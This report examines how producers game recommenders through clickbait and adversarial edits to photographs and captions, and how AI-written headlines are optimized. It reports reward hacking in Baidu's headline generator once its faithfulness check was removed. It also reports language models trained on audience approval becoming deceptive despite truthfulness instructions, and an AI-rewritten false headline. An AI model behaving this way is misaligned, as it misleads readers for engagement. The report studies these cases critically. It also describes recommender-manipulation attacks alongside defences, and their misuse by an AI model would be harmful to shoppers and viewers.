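In 2012, when YouTube still favoured videos that attracted clicks, a group of women who became known as the Reply Girls posted responses to popular videos, using thumbnails that showed their cleavage. The host of a WNYC Studios programme told YouTube's Cristos Goodrow that they also copied the popular videos' tags to game the algorithm. YouTube later acknowledged that its system had rewarded videos for attracting clicks, and mentioned "cleavage thumbnails" as an example.

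In this case, some producers found a profitable combination of thumbnail and tags and used it repeatedly. The case involved only a few channels, and it doesn't measure how thumbnails across YouTube changed when the service switched to watch time later that year.

### German newspapers and Facebook's rules

Jönköping University's *Fascinating discovery* (2021) summarizes a more systematic study of over two million Facebook posts and tweets by news outlets. Marcel Garz, who works at the university, and his co-author followed 37 German outlets with a background in print from January 2013 to June 2017. They trained a classifier on hand-labelled posts, then used it to estimate the probability that each headline was clickbait.

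Facebook made two of the rule changes described earlier during this period. The trend in clickbait didn't change after August 2014, when Facebook began to demote links that people quickly abandoned. Clickbait began to decline after August 2016, when Facebook introduced its headline classifier. It had risen from about 5% of posts in 2013 to a peak of about 7% near the end of 2016, and it was still more common after the second change than before the first.

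According to Business Insider's *Facebook is changing its News Feed to try to stomp out 'clickbait'*, Facebook said in 2016 that it was trying to "change the incentives" for publishers. The decline fits that aim. Publishers may have found it easier to respond to a rule about wording than to one about readers' behaviour, or the first rule may have reduced their reach too little for them to notice.

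The evidence is suggestive but not strong. Facebook's rules applied to all the outlets at once, so there was no comparable group of unaffected publishers. Other events in late 2016 could have changed how newspapers wrote their posts, and the data end only ten months after the second rule began. A service could get better evidence by applying a new rule to randomly chosen publishers, telling them about it, and comparing their later titles with those of the rest.

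Clickbait in the outlets' tweets did not increase after Twitter made algorithmic ranking the default in March 2016, although an increase would be expected if such ranking encourages clickbait. Clickbait on Twitter had been growing slightly before the company began testing its algorithm in 2015, which suggests that publishers compete for attention even in a chronological feed.

Outlets also responded to their audiences, but only slightly. An additional 100,000 likes and shares on an outlet's clickbait was associated with a rise of 1.4 percentage points in the clickbait share of its content the next month. The average outlet's clickbait received about 4,700 likes and shares a month on Facebook, so doubling that number would correspond to a rise of less than 0.1 points.

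Garz and his co-author also found that outlets using more clickbait than the typical outlet tended to cut back the following month, at least on Facebook. Jönköping University describes this as publishers imitating each other. The decline could partly be chance, since an outlet often returns to its normal level after an unusually high month even if it ignores its rivals.

Likes and shares rose until clickbait made up about 21% of an outlet's posts on Facebook and 6% on Twitter, then fell. The model of quality and gaming has a similar limit, beyond which users leave. Producers in that model push gaming close to the limit, but only about 6% of the average German outlet's Facebook posts were clickbait. The newspapers may have held back because of professional standards or fear for their reputation. The 21% figure is also uncertain, because few of these outlets used that much clickbait.

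### Other signs of adaptation

Some evidence shows that the rewards for clickbait changed, but it doesn't show whether producers responded. *The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines* (2019) cites figures from BuzzSumo, a company that tracks how often articles are shared. Before Facebook's 2017 change, the top headlines that withheld information got millions of shares. Afterwards, only two such posts passed 200,000. Publishers may have written fewer of these headlines, or Facebook may have shown them to fewer people. The figures also showed more partisan sharing in recent years, so publishers who gave up clickbait may have had another way to attract attention.

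Publishers on the same service also behave differently. UC Davis' *If a Social Media Post Has Any of These Ten Features* reports that news outlets that began online are much more likely to use clickbait than older ones, and that clickbait brings in likes and reposts. This comparison doesn't involve a change in ranking rules, so the difference could come from the outlets' reputations, audiences or sources of income.

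A publisher can adapt to a ranking rule without knowing what it is, for example by testing several headlines for each article and keeping the one that gets the most clicks. Upworthy tested headlines on its own website, so its tests show how a publisher can pursue clicks but not how it responds to a recommender.

*Playing Google's Game* reports interviews with 12 popular educational YouTubers about how they earned money and how they believed the algorithm promoted their videos. Most wanted above all to share good educational material for free, but they said that common strategies, including clickbait, sometimes got in the way. Their accounts fit the prediction that good content and gaming the algorithm can go together. But all 12 were already popular, so the interviews can't show how many good educational channels avoided clickbait and never found an audience.

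## Can a producer raise an item's rank by altering only its image or text?

Clickbait influences a recommender through people's clicks. If the recommender also uses images and text as inputs, producers can influence it more directly, because the model scores these features before anyone has clicked. A change that the model overrates can raise an item's rank even if people find the item no more attractive or can't see any difference.

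Altering only an item's image or text has raised its rank in tests on stored data, although several of the tests gave the attacker information that a real seller would rarely have. In their survey of recommender robustness, Zhang and colleagues distinguish changes to an item's own information from fake users, whose invented activity promotes an item. They cover only attacks that corrupt training data, partly because many recommenders can't score a new item until the service retrains them. But an altered photograph can take effect after training, when the model scores the item.

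### Why new items are most exposed

A new item has no click history, so the model has to judge it by its features. Suppose a service predicts a click rate *p*<sub>0</sub> from an item's image and text, and gives that prediction the same weight as *k* real impressions. After *n* impressions and *c* clicks, its estimate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{k\,p_0 + c}{k + n}$$

In a hypothetical example, people click a product 5% of the time, but an altered photograph raises the predicted rate to 15%, and the prediction counts as much as 200 impressions (*k* = 200). The estimate starts at 15%, falls to 10% after 200 impressions and 10 clicks, and reaches 5.9% after 2,000 impressions and 100 clicks. The false advantage fades, but by then the product has already had extra exposure. Real recommenders don't use this exact formula, but the parameters they learn for each item have a similar effect.

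### Faint changes to a product photograph

Online shops often let sellers supply their own photographs. Cohen, Sar Shalom and colleagues (2021), in *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems*, studied a seller who knows which public image model the shop uses to turn photographs into numbers, but not how the recommender uses those numbers. The seller uploads many slightly different versions of a photograph, watches how the product's score or rank changes, and combines the faint edits that seem to improve it.

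They tested this on recommenders trained with Amazon data, using 100 random pairs of a shopper and a product. Before the attack, a product almost never appeared in its paired shopper's top 20. The table gives the share of products that appeared there after the attack when the recommender was VBPR.

| What the seller can see | Clothing | Electronics |
|---|---|---|
| The recommender's internal workings | 91% | 60% |
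| The product's score | 58% | 27% |
| The product's place in the full ranking | 53% | 27% |
| Only the top 1% of the ranking | 23% | 50% |

With 100 pairs, many of these figures could be off by about ten percentage points. Sellers who see less generally do worse, but the last electronics figure is an exception.

Each of these attacks targeted one shopper, whose purchase history the seller already knew and had copied into a fake account. When the seller targeted shoppers in general and saw only the top 1% of the ranking, the product reached the top 20 for about 1.6% of shoppers. That would be about 2,000 of the 127,055 people in the clothing data.

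Photographs had barely improved the electronics recommender's accuracy, yet altering them moved products to the top. The average clothing product had only 2.3 recorded interactions and the average electronics product had 7, so the recommenders had little interaction history for many products.

Using the photograph of the most popular product in the same category was much less effective. It raised products by thousands of places on average, but the catalogues contained hundreds of thousands of products, so it almost never moved one into the top 20.

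Cohen and colleagues judged how visible the changes were with a similarity index rather than by asking people. They stopped after 20 rounds of changes because noise then began to show, mostly in plain backgrounds. An attack on one shopper took 640 image updates in the main test, though about 240 could be enough for a similar result on clothing. A shop could make such attacks harder by limiting how often sellers replace their photographs.

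### Photographs of products with little history

*Adversarial Item Promotion* (Liu and Larson, 2021) focuses on new products. *Securing Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two of its attacks. In one, the attacker is an insider who knows how the recommender represents each user. In the other, the attacker uses a popular product as a "hook" and needs access to the image model. A third attack involves editing the photograph with ordinary software.

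In *AUV-Fusion*, Ling, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the insider and hook attacks with their own method, which uses an image generator to alter a photograph slightly. Tastes inferred from real users' histories guide the changes, so the method needs no fake users. They tried to promote the ten products with the fewest interactions, using the histories of 10% of users.

On Amazon data for men's clothing, the new method placed the average target in the top five for 2.0% of VBPR's users, compared with 0.12% for the insider attack and 0.02% for the hook attack. Against DVBPR, which learns its own image features, the new method reached only 0.11%. On data from Tradesy, another fashion site, it reached 0.35% with VBPR.

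The redrawn photographs had some effect even when they weren't tailored to users, reaching the top five for 0.8% of users on the men's clothing data. Ling and colleagues give no figure for the original photographs, so the true gain is unclear. The attacker may not need the shop's own records, since an attack built from Tradesy data reached 1.9% on the Amazon recommender.

Ling and colleagues also showed 100 volunteers 50 pairs of photographs, for five seconds each, and asked which was the original. They report that people found it harder to tell the team's altered images from the originals than those made by the other methods. Shoppers would probably find it harder still, because they wouldn't have the original for comparison.

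### Cleaning photographs and detecting changes

One defence is adversarial training, which trains a model on altered inputs so that small changes affect its scores less. AMR, a version of VBPR trained this way, cut the top-five rate of Ling and colleagues' attack from 2.0% to 0.9% on the men's clothing data. But the insider attack was more effective against AMR than against ordinary VBPR, reaching 0.37% instead of 0.12%.

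Yin and colleagues instead put a filter in front of the recommender to reconstruct a clean version of every photograph. A detector then compares each photograph with its cleaned version and treats a large difference as a sign of tampering. Their main tests used attacks meant to worsen recommendations in general, not to promote one product. For each user, the recommender ranked one product the user had chosen against 100 others. The table shows how often the chosen product made the top ten in the men's clothing data.

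| Photographs | VBPR | AMR | VBPR with filter | VBPR with filter and random resizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.6% | 42.7% | 42.6% | 42.6% |
| Altered in one step | 2.9% | 2.6% | 41.0% | 40.9% |
| Altered in many small steps | 0% | 0% | 8.9% | 27.2% |

The filter barely reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs. It reversed nearly all of the loss from the simpler attack but only part of the loss from the stronger one. It also worked well against Liu and Larson's attacks, reducing the average rise in the target's score by about 97% at a medium strength of alteration.

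The detector was right 88% to 97% of the time on test sets in which about half the photographs had been altered. On a real service, far fewer would be. If the detector is right 95% of the time and one photograph in 1,000 has been altered, then among 100,000 photographs it would flag 95 of the 100 altered ones and 4,995 unaltered ones. A shop couldn't reasonably punish sellers based on a flag alone.

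The attacker in these tests knew how the recommender worked but didn't try to get around the filter. Someone who knew about the filter could look for changes that survive it, so the results may overstate the protection it would give.

### Captions and hashtags on new videos

Video services compress uploads, which can destroy faint changes to a cover image. *Beyond Covers and Titles* simulated this by compressing, resizing and cropping the altered covers. An attack with full access to the model put new videos in the top 500 for 91.5% of the target audience before this processing and 0.6% after it. Captions, stickers and hashtags survived much better because they don't depend on tiny differences between pixels.

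The main experiment used 19,738 short videos and treated comments as signs of interest. The researchers removed all interactions with 1,000 videos to make them "new", then tried to promote 300 of these to people with unrelated interests, for example a cooking video to gamers. Software searched for the combination of cover and title edits that raised each video's rank most, without changing the footage.

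With one of the image and text models tested, the edits raised videos an average of 32 percentile points, or roughly 6,300 places in a catalogue of that size. The share of the target audience with the video in their top 500 rose from 1.5% to 15.2%.

Most of this gain had little to do with the audience's interests. The same search using random words produced 25.7 of the 32 points, and the edits worked almost as well on people outside the target audience. The recommender seems to have favoured packaging that resembled that of successful older videos, whatever the words meant. The researchers didn't ask people whether they liked the edited covers, but random words are unlikely to have made the covers much more appealing.

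The search used the recommender's exact scores, which creators can rarely see. But edits chosen with a substitute model still gained 24 points, so hiding the scores would reduce the problem without removing it. The tests didn't include the second ranking stage that many services use, which might catch some of these videos.

### Limiting what a cover or title can add

The researchers compared several defences, starting from a recommender that uses the cover, title and footage. In the table, NDCG@10 measures accuracy on older videos, and recall is the share of relevant new videos that reach the top 100.

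| Method | Gain from edits, in percentile points | NDCG@10 | Recall for new videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 29.2 | 0.0475 | 11.3% |
| Adversarial training, AMR | 2.4 | 0.0304 | 14.9% |
| Adversarial training, UAT-MC | 16.5 | 0.0413 | 14.2% |
| Training on realistic edits | 16.4 | 0.0409 | 11.4% |
| Footage only | 0 | 0.0210 | 17.0% |

AMR almost eliminated the gain but reduced NDCG@10 by 36%. In a separate test with unfamiliar keywords and fonts, neither form of adversarial training helped, while training on realistic edits cut the gain by almost half. Counterfactual recommendation might also help, but the comparison doesn't include it.

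Using only the footage worked best for new videos and worst for older ones. The researchers therefore propose keeping the ordinary recommender for older videos and scoring new ones mainly from their footage. A new video's cover and title can change its score by no more than a fixed amount γ:

$$\lvert \text{score} - \text{footage score} \rvert \le \gamma$$

With γ at 0.02, the edits gained 5.4 percentile points on average. The limit also guarantees that no cover or title, even one the search never tried, could raise the average gain above 7.5 points. NDCG@10 for the combined list fell by about 4%. But the researchers had chosen a γ of 0.1 before seeing the results, and at that setting the edits still gained 17.4 points.

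A producer who knows about this defence can alter the footage instead. Replacing 5% of a video with footage from a popular one gained 3.4 points, and replacing half gained 23.9. A recommender should respond to real changes in content, but this one can't distinguish new footage the creator filmed from footage the creator copied.

The advantage of footage also depends on the data. On a second set of short videos, a recommender using only footage found slightly fewer relevant new videos than one using every input. A score based on footage still predicts comments or clicks rather than enjoyment.

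### Rewriting text

Cover captions and title hashtags each raised a video's rank by 15 to 20 percentile points on recommenders that relied on content. Hiding the text on covers barely reduced the overall gain from the edits, because titles and hashtags still reached the model. The image models in these recommenders can also treat a written word as if the picture showed the thing it names.

Other researchers have attacked recommenders by rewriting the text. *Beyond Covers and Titles* cites a 2024 study by Oh, Verma and Kumar on recommenders that read item text. It also cites *CheatAgent* (2024), which uses a language model to attack recommenders built on language models. *VENOMREC* (2026) extends such attacks to recommenders whose language models read both images and text.

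### What language models select

A large language model can rank posts from a written instruction, without training on a service's clicks. That might avoid the attribute shortcut, but the model may have biases of its own that producers could exploit. According to Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026), in *Polarization by Default*, X was already using its language model Grok to rank feeds by November 2025.

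Pagan and colleagues tested GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit. They gave a model only the text of 100 posts at a time and asked it to choose ten. Across all the tests, they compared the 54,000 selections with the 540,000 posts shown.

All three models tended to choose more polarized posts. When the instruction was simply "Rank these posts", the selected posts scored about 0.21 higher on a polarization scale from 0 to 1. Of the 13 features studied, polarization had the strongest relationship with selection, with an average *R*² of 0.055, which corresponds to a difference of about half a standard deviation between the selected posts and the full set.

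The models also tended to select posts with longer words, but the strength of this tendency varied greatly with the instruction. When asked for engaging posts, all three selected posts that were more toxic than average, though the effect was small for GPT-4o Mini. When asked for informative posts, they selected less toxic ones.

Word length is a surface feature, but polarization also depends on what a post argues. The models received most short posts in full, so this wasn't a test of titles that misrepresent hidden content. However, Pagan and colleagues cut posts off after 200 characters, so the models had only the openings of longer posts to work from, much like a person judging an article by its headline.

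The audit also doesn't show that rewriting a post would raise its rank, because posts with longer words may differ in other ways. Researchers could test this by giving a model two versions of a post that differ only in wording. If the model still ranked the version with longer words higher, producers could benefit from using them without attracting more readers. Jung and An's untuned language model was barely better than chance at picking the headlines people clicked, so wording that such a model ranks highly may not appeal to people.

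## What changes when software writes the titles and chooses the thumbnails?

A language model can write dozens of headlines for an article in the time an editor needs for one. A service can show several of them to different readers and keep the one that gets the most clicks. It can then use the results to train both the model that writes headlines and the model that chooses among them.

Upworthy's staff ran a similar search by hand, with about four headlines per test. The YouTube creator MrBeast has a team that makes and tests up to 20 thumbnails for each video, according to Social Media Today's *YouTube tests variable display sizes for video thumbnails*. Few producers could do that much work. Software reduces the work enough that the search can run on every item for as long as people keep seeing it, and the platform can run it on the producer's behalf.

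### What a wider search finds

In an invented example, a service picks the most appealing of several candidate headlines for an article. A headline's appeal is the sum of two scores, one for how clearly it tells interested readers what the article offers and one for how much it exaggerates. The two scores vary independently across candidates, each with a standard deviation of 10 points.

On average, the best of three candidates beats a typical one by about 12 points, and the best of 100 beats it by about 35. Either way, half the gain comes from clarity and half from exaggeration, because clicks measure only the total. Choosing from more candidates therefore produces headlines that describe the article better but also exaggerate more. If the generator is then trained on the winners, the next round starts with clearer and more exaggerated headlines. A check that rejects exaggerated candidates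 would shift the gain towards clarity, to the extent that it can detect the exaggeration.

### A headline for each reader

Baidu, the Chinese technology company, has tested such a system on a feed with about 100 million daily users, as described in *Generate to Explore, Select to Exploit* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). Qwen3-14B, a language model with 14 billion parameters, writes the headlines. The engineers first trained it on 30,000 examples to take an item and a profile of the reader and write a list of different headlines in one pass.

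They then improved it by reinforcement learning. To supply the reward, they trained a second model on 8 million pairs of headlines in which one had a much higher CTR than the other. For a headline *y*, the reward is

$$U(y) = r_{\text{click}} + \lambda_1 r_{\text{length}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{faithful}} + \lambda_3 r_{\text{new}}$$

The first term is the second model's estimate of how well the headline will attract clicks. The faithfulness term comes from another model, which penalizes the headline if it is unsafe or disagrees with the facts. The last term measures how many characters differ from the editor's title, so the generator gets a higher reward for departing from that title even when it was accurate. The whole list also gets a bonus for variety.

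A new headline has no click history, so a bandit (the kind of rule described earlier for choosing among options with unknown payoffs) decides how often to show it. For each candidate, including the editor's title, the bandit represents its uncertainty about the click rate θ as

$$\theta \sim \text{Beta}(1 + \text{clicks},\; 1 + \text{impressions} - \text{clicks})$$

For each impression, Thompson sampling draws a random click rate from every candidate headline's distribution and shows the headline with the highest draw. Suppose the editor's title has 50 clicks from 1,000 impressions and a new headline has 6 from 100. The new headline has the higher draw about three-quarters of the time, so it gets most of the traffic and the editor's title gets the rest. If the two rates stayed at 5% and 6% after 10,000 impressions each, the new headline would have the higher draw almost every time. Baidu's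 version stops the trial once there is enough evidence that a headline is better or worse than the editor's, or once the headline reaches its impression limit.

With enough data, a neural network takes over and chooses the headline each reader is predicted to be most likely to click. Its inputs include the reader's age, gender, education, estimated spending level and recent interests. Chen and colleagues say it can learn, for instance, that a certain group prefers titles that arouse curiosity over informative ones.

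They compared several versions with the original headlines on live traffic.

| Version | CTR | Time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Generator trained only on examples | −1.50% | not reported |
| The same generator with a bandit | +1.37% | +0.33% |
| Generator trained on the reward, with a bandit | +2.28% | +0.60% |
| Full system | +2.57% | +0.87% |

Choosing among candidates turned a loss into a gain. Training the generator on the reward produced most of the remaining improvement, and adding the personalized ranker raised click-through rate by only another 0.29 percentage points.

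Chen and colleagues argue that the extra time spent shows that the headlines aren't clickbait, but they don't say whether this is time per user or time per click. Impressions rose by 0.79%, so clicks rose by about 3.4%. If the reported time is each user's total, time per click fell by about 2.4%. That could mean that more readers were disappointed, or just that more people with a mild interest in the subject clicked. The test had no survey or data on likes or bounce rate to distinguish these explanations, and the paper gives no confidence intervals.

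An offline experiment shows more clearly what happens without the faithfulness check. The entailment score in this table estimates how well a headline follows from the content.

| Version | Predicted click score | Entailment score |
|---|---|---|
| Generator trained only on examples | 9.16 | 75.7 |
| Full reward | 11.38 | 80.2 |
| Full reward without the faithfulness check | 12.79 | 47.3 |

Without the check, the generator produced the headlines with its highest predicted click scores, but many no longer matched the content. Chen and colleagues call this reward hacking. Because the generator was trained to raise those scores, they may overstate how many real readers would click. The click-based reward did not prevent misleading headlines. Only the separate check did, and it compares the headline with the content but does not assess the content's quality.

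### Restraining the wording

In *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait*, Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues (2026) try to control exaggeration while the headline is being written. They regard clickbait as ordinary headline techniques taken too far. For example, a headline may hold back some detail to interest readers, but it becomes clickbait when it holds back the essential fact.

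Their system rewrites a neutral headline one word or word fragment at a time. Before each choice, two smaller models score every candidate continuation, and the system adjusts the language model's own preference:

$$\text{score} = \ln p_{\text{LLM}} + \lambda_{\text{pos}}\, S_{\text{engaging}} - \lambda_{\text{neg}}\, S_{\text{clickbait}}$$

Here *S*<sub>engaging</sub> measures the techniques the editor has asked for, and *S*<sub>clickbait</sub> is the estimated probability, from 0 to 1, that the headline so far is clickbait. In the examples with clickbait control, λ<sub>neg</sub> was 1, so the clickbait model can reduce the odds of one word relative to another by a factor of at most about 2.7. If the language model prefers a sensational word to a plain one by 3 to 1, the engagement scores are equal, and the sensational word raises the clickbait score from 0.1 to 0.9, the preference falls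 only to about 1.35 to 1. A larger λ<sub>neg</sub> would reduce the preference further.

Aperstein and colleagues trained the clickbait model on real Reuters headlines, which served as neutral examples, and on versions that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten using up to three clickbait techniques each. On held-out examples, the model distinguished the two kinds with an AUROC above 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

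However, people wrote all the neutral headlines and GPT-4o-mini wrote all the clickbait, so the clickbait model may have learned partly to recognize GPT-4o-mini's style, a shortcut of the kind Geirhos and colleagues described. That would make it unreliable in a system where a language model writes every headline. The researchers could have tested this by also asking GPT-4o-mini for neutral rewrites.

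They illustrate the results with five headlines but report no reader ratings or live test. The examples don't consistently support their view that the controlled versions are more restrained. For a report on Lockheed Martin winning a $450 million Pentagon contract, the uncontrolled version includes a question about what is behind the investment. The controlled version leaves out the amount, calls the deal "lucrative" and adds the question "But at What Cost to Taxpayers?" The article may not contain an answer, and the scoring formula has no term for whether it does. Baidu's check would be better suited to catching this mismatch between headline and article, while a model of wording could catch sensational wording in a headline that is accurate.

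### Different pictures for different viewers

Netflix began choosing pictures for individual viewers before image generators were practical. *Artwork Personalization at Netflix* (2017) describes how a viewer who watched many romances might see a picture of Matt Damon and Minnie Driver for *Good Will Hunting*, while one who watched comedies might see Robin Williams. A bandit algorithm that took account of the viewer chose among pictures prepared in advance. Netflix's engineers also looked at the quality of the viewing that followed, so that the system wouldn't learn to favour pictures that made people press play and then give up.

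Both pictures show something in the film, but they may create different expectations. A comedy fan who sees Robin Williams could expect a comedy and get a drama. In 2018, some Black subscribers complained that Netflix had promoted films to them with pictures of Black actors who had only small parts. Netflix said it didn't use members' race to personalize pictures. A system can still produce such a pattern from viewing histories alone, if people with similar histories tend to respond to similar faces.

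YouTube now combines this kind of selection with generation. It had offered AI suggestions for thumbnails since September 2024, according to PPC Land. In July 2026, it added thumbnail generation to Ask Studio, its AI assistant for creators. A creator can ask for a thumbnail for a long video, then adjust the colours and layout by chatting. YouTube says the result will suit the video's themes and the creator's style.

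YouTube announced further tools on 23 September 2026. IT之家's *YouTube 推出全新 AI 智能体，能帮创作者“翻红”老视频* reports that YouTube's AI assistant can generate titles and thumbnails from an uploaded video. It can also find old videos that fit a current news event and suggest new titles or thumbnails. The changes could help people find a useful explanation of the event, or make an old video look like news. With the creator's permission, the assistant can automatically test new thumbnails on older videos, according to RTTNews' *YouTube Adds AI Tools To Help Creators Optimise Videos* (2026).

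Another new tool, dynamic thumbnails, lets a creator supply up to three images for one video. YouTube then matches them to different groups of viewers (Spider's Web, *Ten sam film na YouTubie, trzy różne wersje*, 2026). An ordinary test selects one thumbnail for everyone, but this tool can keep all three in use. IT之家 says the aim is to increase watch time, while RTTNews refers more generally to viewer engagement.

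*Neal Mohan bets YouTube's future on brand deals and 35-country affiliates* (Rijo, 2026) reports that some creators fear such tools will make channels look alike. Baidu's experiments give this worry some support. Without the bonus for variety, the headlines written for each item became much more similar, but their predicted click score hardly changed, so optimizing for clicks alone would do little to keep headlines varied.

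### Why the winner is the one with the most watch time

YouTube's existing tests compare up to three titles, thumbnails or combinations of the two for up to two weeks. PPC Land reports that YouTube then shows everyone the version that produced the most watch time per impression. YouTube's *A/B test titles & thumbnails* warns that many outside tools choose by click-through rate alone, and explains that YouTube doesn't because a good title or thumbnail should also help people avoid videos that aren't for them.

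Watch time per impression is the click-through rate multiplied by the average watch time per view. The invented thumbnails below all belong to the same video, which interested viewers watch for six minutes and disappointed viewers leave after one.

| Thumbnail | Interested viewers per 1,000 impressions | Disappointed viewers | Minutes watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 40 | 0 | 240 |
| Misleading | 20 | 60 | 180 |
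| Exaggerated | 40 | 40 | 280 |

The plain thumbnail ranks last by CTR. It ranks above the misleading one by watch time, because the misleading one drives away half the interested viewers. The exaggerated thumbnail still gets more watch time than the plain one, because it attracts the same 40 interested people and adds 40 minutes from people who regretted clicking.

A disappointed viewer can't watch for less than zero minutes, so an extra click never reduces total watch time. A deceptive thumbnail lowers the total only when it deters people who would have watched longer. The penalty for disappointed clicks described earlier would fix this. If each early departure subtracted two minutes, the exaggerated thumbnail would score 200 and the plain one would win.

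Testing thumbnails on a single video avoids one flaw of watch time, its bias towards long videos, because every thumbnail leads to the same footage. The bias may return with another tool YouTube announced in September, which compares three cuts of a video. IT之家 reports that the cut with the most watch time wins, and that YouTube can apply it automatically after seven days. Amjad Hanif, an executive responsible for YouTube's creator products, said the system would keep the three cuts from differing too much. If their lengths differ, a slower cut could still win because it takes longer to reach the point.

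### When a platform rewrites someone else's headline

YouTube creators supply or approve their own titles and thumbnails, but Google has rewritten news publishers' headlines. In December 2025, The Verge reported that Google Discover, the news feed on many phones, was showing some users short AI-written headlines in place of the originals. According to one, the price of Valve's Steam Machine, a games console, had been revealed, but Valve hadn't announced a price and the Ars Technica article beneath the headline didn't say it had. In January 2026, Google told The Verge that the headlines were now a feature and performed well for user satisfaction.

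The false headline may not have come from an attempt to get clicks, since a model can also make a mistake when it shortens a title. The effect on readers is the same as that of clickbait, and they may blame the publisher, whose original headline was accurate. A producer's concern for its reputation also protects readers less when the producer doesn't write the headline.

### Training on a simulated audience

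Testing on real people takes time and impressions, so a developer might train a generator on simulated readers instead. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied how this affects accuracy. They trained two language models of about 8 billion parameters to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts about news articles. Other language models, each assigned a personality, played the audience and chose between competing messages. El and Zou then trained the writing models on the winning messages, and in one version also on the audience's explanations.

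In the results El and Zou highlight, sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. Election messages won 4.9% more votes and contained 22.3% more disinformation. Engagement with social media posts rose by 7.5%, while disinformation almost tripled, rising by 188.6%. These are all relative changes, and they occurred even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

The experiment shows that a generator can become less truthful when it is rewarded only for approval, but not how often this would happen with human readers. Jung and An's similarly sized, untuned model was poor at predicting which headlines people click, so a simulated audience may reward claims that real people would ignore or distrust. The simulated audience also never buys the product or reads the article, so its approval can't reflect later disappointment.

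### Better descriptions or bigger promises

Personalized titles and thumbnails can help people most when an item has several real attractions. A documentary about a bridge might interest both engineers and local historians, but a single picture may not appeal to both. Showing each group the part it cares about would bring in more people who enjoy the film. But the same software could also learn which viewers respond to an exaggerated picture and show it only to them. Either practice could raise CTR, so a higher CTR wouldn't show which one was responsible.

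The effect on the recommender depends partly on what the service records. If the service doesn't log which thumbnail each person saw, the recommender will attribute clicks that the best thumbnail attracted to the video itself, and rank that video higher everywhere.

If the log does record the version, the tests provide data on several thumbnails for the same video, which ordinary click data lacks. The service can then estimate how much of a video's CTR comes from its packaging. If it also chose versions at random for a small share of viewers and surveyed some of those who clicked, it could estimate the number of satisfied and disappointed clicks per 1,000 impressions for each thumbnail. A thumbnail that described the video better would add satisfied clicks but few disappointed ones. In the invented example, the exaggerated thumbnail would add 40 disappointed clicks and no satisfied ones,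 so the service would reject it under this test but select it if it used watch time.
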